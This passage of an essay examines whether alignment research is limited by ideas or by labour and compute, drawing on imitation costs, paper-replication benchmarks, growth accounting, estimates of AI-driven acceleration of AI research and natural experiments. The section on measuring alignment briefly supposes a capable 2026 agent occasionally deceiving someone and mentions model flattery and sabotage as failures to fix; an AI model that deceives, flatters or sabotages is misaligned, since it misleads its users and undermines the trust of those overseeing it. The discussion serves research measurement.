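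METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a less biased view than the workers themselves. Managers in alignment research may have biases of their own, especially if they are asking for a larger team. Asking both managers and workers would help, as would returning to the same people later. Unlike an account of the past decade, a team leader's prediction that doubling the team will halve the time to a result can be proved wrong within a year or two.

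Surveys could also include a few questions whose answers can be checked against records. Suppose a company gives extra computing power to a random half of its alignment projects, and the teams that receive it say their output doubled when records show it rose 20%. Readers would then have reason to discount similar claims elsewhere in the survey. That would be better than no discount, though one based on claims about running experiments might not fit claims about having ideas.

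A missing idea is the hardest thing to detect with a survey. Gelles and colleagues asked how often researchers had abandoned projects for lack of computing, data or people, and respondents could answer because they knew what they lacked. Researchers can't report that they abandoned a project for lack of an idea they have never imagined. They are more likely to say that they ran out of time, which the survey will record as a shortage of labour. Similarly, Mansfield's executives could say which academic research they had needed only because they already had it.

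For this reason, researchers can probably say more about the role of ideas in completed advances. One could ask them to write the page of advice they would most like to have had on the first day, and to estimate how long the project would then have taken. If a two-year project would have taken two months, the team mostly lacked information, but if it would still have taken twenty months, most of the time went on other work. The page might contain the result of a long search, such as the right filament for a light bulb, so the survey should also ask how much of the time was spent testing candidates. Unlike most counterfactual estimates, this one can be tested by giving the page to another competent team and timing them.

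## What does it cost to repeat a result once the idea is known?

The *imitation cost ratio* is the cost of repeating a result once its idea is known, divided by the cost of first achieving it. One way to measure it is to time a second team that has the first team's page of advice. A ratio of 0.1 means the second team needed a tenth of the money. The *imitation time ratio* is the same comparison for time. The two can differ because an imitator can often pay to go faster.

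Economists originally compared the costs of copying and developing a product to study the incentive to innovate. If rivals can copy a new product for much less than it cost to develop, a firm has less reason to develop it.

### What imitators pay

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of copying the other 14. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

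For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as inventing. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much. Mansfield found that copying was often this expensive because the innovator had know-how from making related products. Patents don't reveal such know-how, and rivals couldn't easily get it.

The average of 0.65 is hard to interpret because the costs included building factories and starting up marketing as well as research. Suppose an innovator spends $5 million on research and $10 million on a factory and marketing. A rival who needs no research still spends $10 million, so the ratio of the rival's cost to the innovator's is 0.67. The average is therefore compatible with the research having been almost free to repeat.

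Patents also raise the ratio, because a rival that fully understands an idea may still have to pay to invent around the patent. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying their patented products by a median of 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs. But a patent also has to disclose information. Two of the unpatented products would have been cheaper to copy if they had been patented, because the innovator had kept the essential information secret.

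Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how much it cost to duplicate a rival's innovation, as a percentage of the innovator's spending on research and development. The table shows, for new products, how many industries had a median answer in each range.

| New product | 50% or less | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or timely copying impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
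| **Major, patented** | 5 | 17 | 63 | 42 |
| **Major, unpatented** | 18 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| **Typical, patented** | 20 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| **Typical, unpatented** | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 |

In just over half of the industries, a rival could copy a typical unpatented product for half the original research cost or less. Major products cost more to copy and usually took one to three years. These figures are managers' opinions and have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Managers in the same industry also disagreed so much that the cost differences between industries were not significant at the 1% level.

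Levin and colleagues also found that managers rated doing their own research as the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of licensing it or taking the product apart. Many imitators were therefore partly rediscovering the idea, which makes the ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost in industry higher than it would be if the innovator had explained everything.

### What a low ratio leaves open

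If a second team repeats a result for less money with the same tools and prices, the difference must be what the first team spent to get information that the second team already had. That information may not have come from an insight, so a low cost of repetition doesn't show that the idea was the expensive part.

Suppose one of 200 candidate methods works, and each costs $1,000 to test. A team that tests them all spends $200,000. Anyone who hears which method works can repeat the result for $1,000, so the ratio of repeat cost to discovery cost is 0.005. Yet the team got the idea purely by testing candidates, as happened with the light bulb's filament, and a team with twice as many testers could have finished in half the time.

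Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a similar case from May 2026, in which the company let two AI coding agents search for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Over two weeks, the agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of time on Nvidia's H200 chips, and cut the number of steps from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. Someone with the winning recipe could check it in one run, or perhaps ten to average out luck, so the ratio of runs needed to repeat the result to runs used to find it is at most about 0.001. The agents may have had some clever ideas, but the ratio would be about as low if they had been guessing. Methods found by automated alignment researchers can also take a lot of compute to find and little to repeat.

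The ratio also depends on whose costs we count. If 200 firms had each tested one of the candidates, the successful firm and its imitator would each have spent $1,000, giving a ratio of 1 for the same search. Mansfield and colleagues got their innovation costs from the firms that succeeded, so their ratios leave out what other firms spent on failures.

One way to separate insight from search is to vary what the second team knows. A team that knows the winning method spends $1,000. A team that has the list of 200 candidates, but doesn't know which one works, must test about half of them on average, so it spends about $100,000, for a ratio of about 0.5. A team that knows only the goal may never think of the list. Comparing the first two teams measures the value of the testing, and comparing the last two measures the value of thinking of the candidates, which is closer to what people usually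 mean by insight.

### When repetition stays expensive

A high ratio is more informative because it suggests that the work is expensive even for someone who has the idea. To measure the positions of a billion stars again, astronomers would need another space telescope and years of observations, however well the first team explained its methods.

This only holds if the second team has the idea. Researchers often rely on *tacit knowledge* that they can't put into words or don't think to write down. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s, he found that none had succeeded using written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. A laboratory that spent two years failing to copy the laser from a journal article would have had a high ratio, but mostly because it lacked information. We could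 check for this by sending someone from the first team to help. If the work then takes much less effort, the second team was missing part of the idea.

AI agents make it easier to run such tests. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares agents that had a research paper and its published code with agents that had a record of the same research organised for AI systems to use. On 150 tasks drawn from 15 papers, agents with the paper and code succeeded 57.4% of the time. Agents with the record did better on eight of the papers, worse on two and about the same on five. In a separate test, agents with notes on earlier failed attempts found a useful first step sooner but didn't always finish ahead. Some of the effort of repeating published work therefore goes into recovering what the paper left out or made hard to find, although in these tests that was far from all of it.

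### Prices, tools and knowing that it can be done

Teams usually repeat a result after computing has become cheaper. Suppose a result needed $1 million of computing and the price then halves every two years. Four years later, the same computing costs $250,000. The ratio of repeat cost to original cost is 0.25 even if the second team learned nothing from the first and repeated all its failed experiments. Counting calculations instead of dollars removes the effect of falling prices.

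Better tools are harder to correct for, because they save labour as well as money. Suppose the first team needed 100 days, partly because it had to write software that is now free. A team that knows the idea can repeat the result today in 10 days, which gives a ratio of 0.1. But if a team without the idea could now find the result in 20 days, knowing the idea only halves the work, and the other 80 days of savings come from the tools. It is better to compare two teams working today, one with the idea and one without. This is rarely possible for a famous result, because everyone competent has heard of it.

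Knowing that something is possible can also be valuable. In the 200-method example, a team that wasn't sure any of the methods worked might reasonably give up after 100 failures. A team that had heard of someone else's success would keep going, even if it knew nothing about how they did it. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work. The Soviet Union tested one four years later, but it also had detailed designs from spies, so we can't use the speed of its project to measure how much that knowledge alone helped. Any measured imitation cost already reflects this advantage, since nobody can set out to repeat a result without knowing that it exists.

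### Replicating AI papers

Machine learning is a good field for measuring repetition, because researchers can give the same paper to many AI agents and control what else they see. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference, writing the code from scratch without seeing the original code. An author of each paper helped break it down into requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers, and an AI judge marked each one as met or not.

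The papers alone did not contain everything needed, so the authors supplied clarifications. Even with these, the best agent in the main test scored only 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning to attempt three of the papers. Their best of three attempts at each paper averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model.

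Agents now score far higher. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported scores of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max model, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The ideas in the 20 papers didn't change between 2025 and 2026, so the cost of repeating a result depends as much on who repeats it as on the result itself.

Some of the increase might come from memorization. Most of the original code is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that it might end up in future models' training data. An agent that recalls the code is not redoing the work. To reduce this problem, *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) tests agents only on papers released after 2025, and compares the performance of the agents' code with that of the official code.

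Agents do much worse outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best combination earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced the results of only 13 tasks. For 71 other tasks, none of the ten fully reproduced the result. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they were weakest at validating their work. Letting them take more steps did not necessarily help, so too little effort doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

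None of these benchmarks gives an imitation cost ratio, because they don't record what the original research cost. If, as a rough guess, a typical PaperBench paper took two people six months, or about 2,000 hours, then the human replicators spent 2.4% of that time and met 41% of the requirements by weight. The remaining requirements might have taken much longer, but the ratio would probably still have been low. As with the 200 methods, we couldn't tell from a low ratio whether the original researchers had spent most of their time thinking or trying things that failed.

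### Telling an agent part of the idea

A benchmark based on a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, comes closer to separating ideas from effort. Volunteers in the speedrun try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

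Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these records into tasks. An agent starts with the code for the previous record and tries to match the next one, with or without hints about what the person who set it had done. Its score is the share of the improvement that it recovers,

(t₀ − tₐ) / (t₀ − t₁),

where t₀ is the old record, t₁ is the new one and tₐ is the agent's time. If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets down to 9, it scores 50%. The table gives average scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, usually the best of the four models tested. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

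| What the agent was told | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the new record | Under 20% |
| A description in ordinary language | 16–26% |
| A summary in the style of a short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

A description of the idea in words hardly helped o3-mini, but an outline of the program roughly doubled its score. Even with the outline, the agent recovered less than half of the improvement, so it seems to have had trouble turning an idea into working code. DeepSeek's R1 model generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to make complicated changes and introduced bugs. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third, even with all the hints.

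These scores measure how far an agent gets on a fixed budget. To calculate a cost ratio, researchers would have to let the agents run until they matched the record, then compare the costs with and without the hints. The agents in 2025 were too weak for this, since many would never have matched the record.

Newer agents have attempted speedruns without hints, but on different tasks, so their scores can't be added to the table. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that in May the better of two models on NanoGPT-Bench recovered 9.3% of five months of human progress with a fixed amount of computing. In August, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. Claude Fable 5 cut the count from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

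The agents in the August test had no internet access, yet Prime Intellect found that every winning ingredient resembled something already in the literature, and that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The agents had probably learned the ingredients in training. In terms of the earlier example, they already had most of the list of candidates and needed the runs to test which ones worked together. It is still hard to say how much human work this replaced. METR (2026) cautions that AI contributions to such problems are hard to measure against human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

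Full instructions for the human record could have helped Fable 5 close at most the remaining 18% of the gap, but could have helped GPT-5.6 Sol close nearly two thirds of it. How much it helps to be told an idea therefore depends on the agent, and a test with hints would have to be repeated for each new generation of agents.

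## Can the growth of a field be divided between ideas and inputs?

Economists use *growth accounting* to explain the progress of a whole field over decades. They measure how much each input grew, estimate how much that should have added to output, and subtract that estimate from the actual growth in output. They call the remainder productivity and often treat it as the contribution of ideas.

Suppose a country's output grows by 3% a year, while its workforce grows by 1% and its stock of machines and buildings by 4%. Economists usually weight each input's growth by that input's share of national income. If wages are 70% of income and returns on capital are 30%, the inputs account for 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4%, or 1.9 percentage points of growth. The other 1.1 points are growth in *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of combined input.

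The remainder includes ideas, but also anything the economists left out or measured badly. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a measure of our ignorance. The remainder also doesn't show how much research the ideas took. If a government doubles its research budget and productivity rises, the rise is counted in the remainder even if the researchers only tested one material after another. To separate ideas from the effort of finding them, economists need a second calculation with research as the input.

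### The law of motion

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is the level of technology, such as a country's productivity, so the left side is the growth rate of A. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets how productive research is in general.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by 41%, and if λ is 0, doubling them has no effect. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once the technology is twice as good.

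λ is close to 1 in a labour-limited field and close to 0 in an insight-limited one. When Nate Soares says that alignment researchers don't stack, he is saying that λ is low.

Economists more often report the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β, because they can estimate it from very little data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain the method in *Estimating Idea Production*. If technology and research both grow at steady rates, the two sides of the equation stay equal only if λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of technology. So r is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research. If r is 0.5, each doubling of research comes with a 41% improvement in the technology.

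We can't tell from r whether a field is labour-limited. For example, r is 0.5 when λ is 1 and β is 2, but also when λ is 0.1 and β is 0.2. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress in the first case but raise it by only 7% in the second.

### Moore's law

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues give the standard example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Companies kept the supply of ideas steady only by spending more on it, which the growth in transistor numbers alone doesn't show.

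Research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 5. For the US economy as a whole, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27. This makes chip research look almost 20 times as rewarding, but r depends on how we measure the technology. If we count transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the same progress gives half the growth rate, and r falls to 2.5. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether A should be a given measure, its logarithm or its exponential.

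Bloom and colleagues also assumed in their main estimates that λ is 1. If so, falling output per researcher means that ideas are getting harder to find. If λ is less than 1, the fall could also mean that researchers get in one another's way when there are more of them.

### Unknown inputs and inferred outputs

Often nobody knows which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they didn't know how to add up the research behind electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed to it. Similarly, for chess programs, we could count the people who work on the best programs, or everyone in the world who works on programs that play games. In a young field, the narrower count can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and this faster growth makes r look smaller. Both counts omit the computing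 used for experiments.

Output can be just as uncertain, because economists infer productivity from other figures. One study put China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 at 3.6% a year. Another, using a different output series, put it close to zero. Any estimate of research's effect on Chinese productivity would depend almost entirely on which study one believed.

Even when the figures are good, they may not show that research had any effect. Using US data, Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that λ is 0, which would mean that the amount of research makes no difference to growth (p = 0.13). American research may still have mattered, but research and productivity both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is very hard to tell the effect of more research from the effect of an advancing technology. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data were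 worth only about three independent observations. The claim that a growing number of researchers raised US productivity therefore has to rest on other evidence.

Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record how many tests of proposed changes they complete each day. The number of tests varied more independently of the program's progress, so they could reject the hypothesis of no effect (p = 0.004). They estimated λ at 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests made progress about 31% faster. They estimated r at about 0.8, whereas dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4. Even this result is tentative, since people may run more tests when the program is already improving quickly.

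Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. This is the clearest new idea in the data, but in the fitted model it counts as a large random shock. The model measures the average effect of testing and cannot explain where the neural network came from.

### How much did better methods improve AI?

In AI, the usual measure of better methods is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better training method cuts the computing needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 1,000 hours on a certain chip and a new one needs 100, the gain is 10.

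In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of historical models to estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computing used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is 11.3 factors of ten, and better methods contributed 4.3 of them, or 38%.

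Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found a similar split by measuring how much AI helped people at work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%. Merali attributed 56% of the gains to more computing and 44% to better algorithms, but the share for algorithms is another remainder. It covers whatever improved with a model's release date once the amount of computing was held fixed, including better training data.

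In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing it then needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most individual changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Using other people's results, they estimated that the innovations they didn't test added less than another factor of ten. The combined gain is therefore less than a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain.

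Their explanation is that some innovations improve efficiency more when more computing is used. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They estimate that the gain was about 77-fold with the amounts of computing typical in 2017.

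They found another gain of this kind in how developers divide computing between making a model larger and training it on more text. An influential 2020 paper recommended putting most of any extra computing into size. In 2022, a DeepMind paper about a model called Chinchilla showed that size and text should grow in equal proportion. The correction makes little difference for small models and more for large ones.

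Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolated to the computing used in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. These two changes together contributed a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The other innovations together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

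The 88% is a share of what Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, which is 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000. Part of that gap may be an error in the original estimate. They cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the 22,000 could be about ten times too high, because models that used more computing also tended to look more efficient. Their own figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

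### Why 21.7 became 7.9

Gundlach and colleagues got a combined gain of 21.7 when they multiplied the gains they had measured separately, but only 7.9 when they compared a model that had all the changes with one that had none.

Multiplying the gains can count the same benefit more than once if the components depend on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with two modern components needs 100 hours of training, 300 if we remove either component, and 400 if we remove both. Each component seems to cut training time by a factor of 3, which suggests a factor of 9 for the pair, but the pair cuts it only by a factor of 4. The same kind of overlap is why the shares of cancers attributed to smoking and alcohol added up to 142%. If we had instead started with the old model and added one component at a time, each would have cut training from 400 hours to 300, a factor of 1.33. That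 suggests a factor of 1.8 for the pair, which is much too low.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model we choose as the reference. Suppose that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubles whenever training compute grows tenfold, and that after 2017 compute grows a thousandfold but nobody has another idea. Methods would seem to become eight times as efficient when compared with an LSTM, but wouldn't improve at all when compared with the 2017 Transformer, because only spending on compute changed.

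The Transformer's gain is larger when more computing is available. This undermines the calculation that gave better methods 38% of the credit, which assumes that a method's gain is the same at every scale. The extra efficiency at large scale required both the idea and the computing, like the 60 joint points in the worked example of the Shapley value. A laboratory that could afford only small models got less than a hundredfold gain from the same published ideas.

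Progress at small scale may not have been so slow, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of less than 100-fold over the eleven years to 2023. Some of the difference may arise because the 700-fold figure covers a later period and GPT-2 was about fifty times as large as the biggest model Gundlach and colleagues trained.

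An innovation that these accounts count as a better method may itself have come from scaled effort. The Chinchilla rule can be stated in one sentence, but researchers trained more than 400 models to find it. In growth accounting, the rule would get the same credit if someone had derived it by hand.

### When the output becomes an input

AI systems now help with AI research, so improvements in AI can speed up further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues added this feedback to Jones's equation, with A as the efficiency of training methods. In the simplest version, progress accelerates even if the other inputs don't grow, as long as the help from better AI outweighs β, the tendency of further progress to get harder.

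They tested for this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, is 9% since the launch of coding agents. By that estimate, progress is still below the threshold, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger. But people can misjudge even whether a tool saves them time, so the gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring.

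METR tried to measure the feedback inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

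The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, before the analysis included Anthropic's latest internal models.

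METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*), but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

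### Several explanations for the same speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both training computing and the efficiency of training methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in methods.

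Researchers also need computing to test their methods. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, λ for labour is 0.5, so making improvement two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. This is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report, but both figures are uncertain. If λ were 0.7, tripling the rate would take less than five times as much labour.

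This calculation assumes that experimental computing keeps growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. AI's labour would then account for 55% of the 80% that METR credits to AI, or 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

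Tadepalli and METR could both be right. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers more productive, without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the computing. AI's counterfactual impact would include both, even though its labour contributed less than half directly. Someone deciding whether to restrict research computing would care more about the direct contributions. Since Cotra reports that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, we can't tell how METR treated the extra computing.

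Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier rather than from more effort, and gives the example of faster progress from reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. In Jones's equation this would be a rise in θ, which is supposed to be constant. A new idea that opens up many easy improvements could cause such a rise. Anyone who assumed that θ was fixed would credit the improvements to whichever input was growing at the time, which in 2026 was AI labour.

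There is some evidence for a human contribution of this kind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify behind the jump in capability of Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible but would not publish the details of the advance. This doesn't contradict METR's 80%, which is about the acceleration in October 2026. But the index had been rising faster for a year by then, so the measured doubling may include an advance that people made largely by themselves.

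### What would alignment measure?

AI companies have a measurable output, which is how well their models predict text. That measure meant roughly the same thing in 2012 and 2023, so researchers can compare how much computing it took to reach a given level in each year. Alignment has no comparable measure for the whole field. The share of tests in which a model misbehaves depends on the tests and on the model's capabilities. A chatbot from 2022 might deceive nobody in a year of use because it couldn't carry out a plan, while a much better aligned agent from 2026 might occasionally deceive someone. If we compared their failure rates, we might wrongly conclude that alignment had got worse.

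For a single failure, researchers could keep the model and the test fixed and compare the resources that older and newer methods need to fix it. Suppose a 2023 method needs 10,000 training examples to reduce how often a particular open model agrees with false statements to 2% of tests, and a 2026 method needs 500. The 2026 method is then 20 times as efficient, if it does no more damage to the model's other abilities. Automated researchers have already worked on failures that can be measured in this way, so the figures should not be hard to collect.

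How to combine such figures into an output for the field is much less clear. If fixing flattery comes to need a twentieth of the resources it once did, and detecting sabotage needs as much as before, the average depends on how much we care about each. The gains may also shrink with scale, whereas those from Transformers grow. A method that relies on people checking a model's answers could work very well on a small model but fail on a larger one whose answers people can't follow. The gain measured on the small model would be real, but we could infer little from it about the systems that alignment researchers worry about most.

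The inputs would be hard to count too. Learning from human feedback grew out of research on both reinforcement learning and safety, so it is unclear whose hours to include, and AI companies rarely publish how much computing power each project used. The series would also be very short. If research effort and results were as closely correlated as they are in the US data, ten years of annual figures would provide about half as much information as one independent observation for estimating λ and β separately.

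When data are scarce, researchers can start with a broad guess about λ and β and update it on whatever is available. Erdil and colleagues did this for four areas of software, using a single figure for the overall improvement in each. For linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, the 90% range for r was 0.25 to 3.1. With so little data, they couldn't check whether Jones's equation fitted the field.

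The Stockfish record is a more promising model because it is detailed and its developers' effort varied from day to day. An alignment team working on one measurable failure could log its tests, its researchers' hours and its best result each day. After a year or two it might have enough data to estimate λ for that failure. The estimate would be more convincing if the team's effort rose and fell for reasons unrelated to how well the work was going, such as holidays or a shortage of chips.

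## What happens when experiments vary ideas and effort separately?

Sometimes an outside event takes away one of a field's inputs for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. Economists call this a natural experiment because they can compare researchers who lost the input with similar researchers who kept it. Researchers have also run deliberate experiments in which they chose who worked on which ideas, including two in 2026 on alignment problems.

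### Losing people and losing laboratories

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. About a decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities. A 10% loss of human capital (the scientists and their abilities) lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

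This doesn't establish that ideas matter more than resources, because universities lost the dismissed scientists' working hours as well as their ideas. The comparison also depends on how easily a university can replace what it has lost. It could rebuild a lecture hall from the old plans, but it couldn't replace a physicist like Max Born, whom Göttingen lost in 1933.

Some equipment is just as hard to replace. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about 100 fires, accidents and similar events at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average, and their output showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

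Scientists suffered lasting harm when they lost equipment and materials they had made themselves. Those who lost only things they could buy recovered within two years. In 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. The scientists presumably still knew how they had developed the strains, so they had lost years of accumulated work rather than an idea. A lasting drop in output is therefore weak evidence that ideas were lost.

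Heads of older laboratories who lost specialised equipment tended to change topic, and their output recovered. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that the old equipment had kept them working on topics with little left to discover, although they acknowledge that scientists in older laboratories may also have been more senior and had better access to resources.

### When a leading scientist dies

A better way to isolate ideas is to look at which colleagues become less productive when a scientist dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. The coauthors were faculty members rather than students. Their quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower.

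The coauthors who suffered most were those working on topics close to the star's own, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that they had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas". If the main loss had been the star's practical help, those who had worked with the star closely and recently should have suffered most, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. If it had been access to money, the effect should have been larger when the star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, but it was not. The loss of ideas seems the most likely explanation, although people who work on similar topics may also share materials, like the strains that burned in Santa Cruz.

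A star scientist's death can reduce coauthors' output without reducing the field's. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared 3,076 narrow subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had survived. After a death, the star's collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had fully offset the decrease.

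The newcomers mostly came from other fields. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep them out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure and to have entered once that person was gone.

People with other ideas for these subfields were working elsewhere. An estimate of a leading scientist's counterfactual impact should therefore include the work that the scientist's presence discouraged. The outsiders also had to take time away from other work, so science as a whole may have gained less than the subfields did.

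### Equal work on different ideas

A scientist's death removes their ideas and labour together. To separate the two, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned each of 43 experienced researchers an idea and paid them to carry it out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. All were new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias and factual accuracy.

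The participants could adjust details such as which dataset to use, but could not substantially change the method. They each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had scored the ideas in an earlier study, before anyone had tried them.

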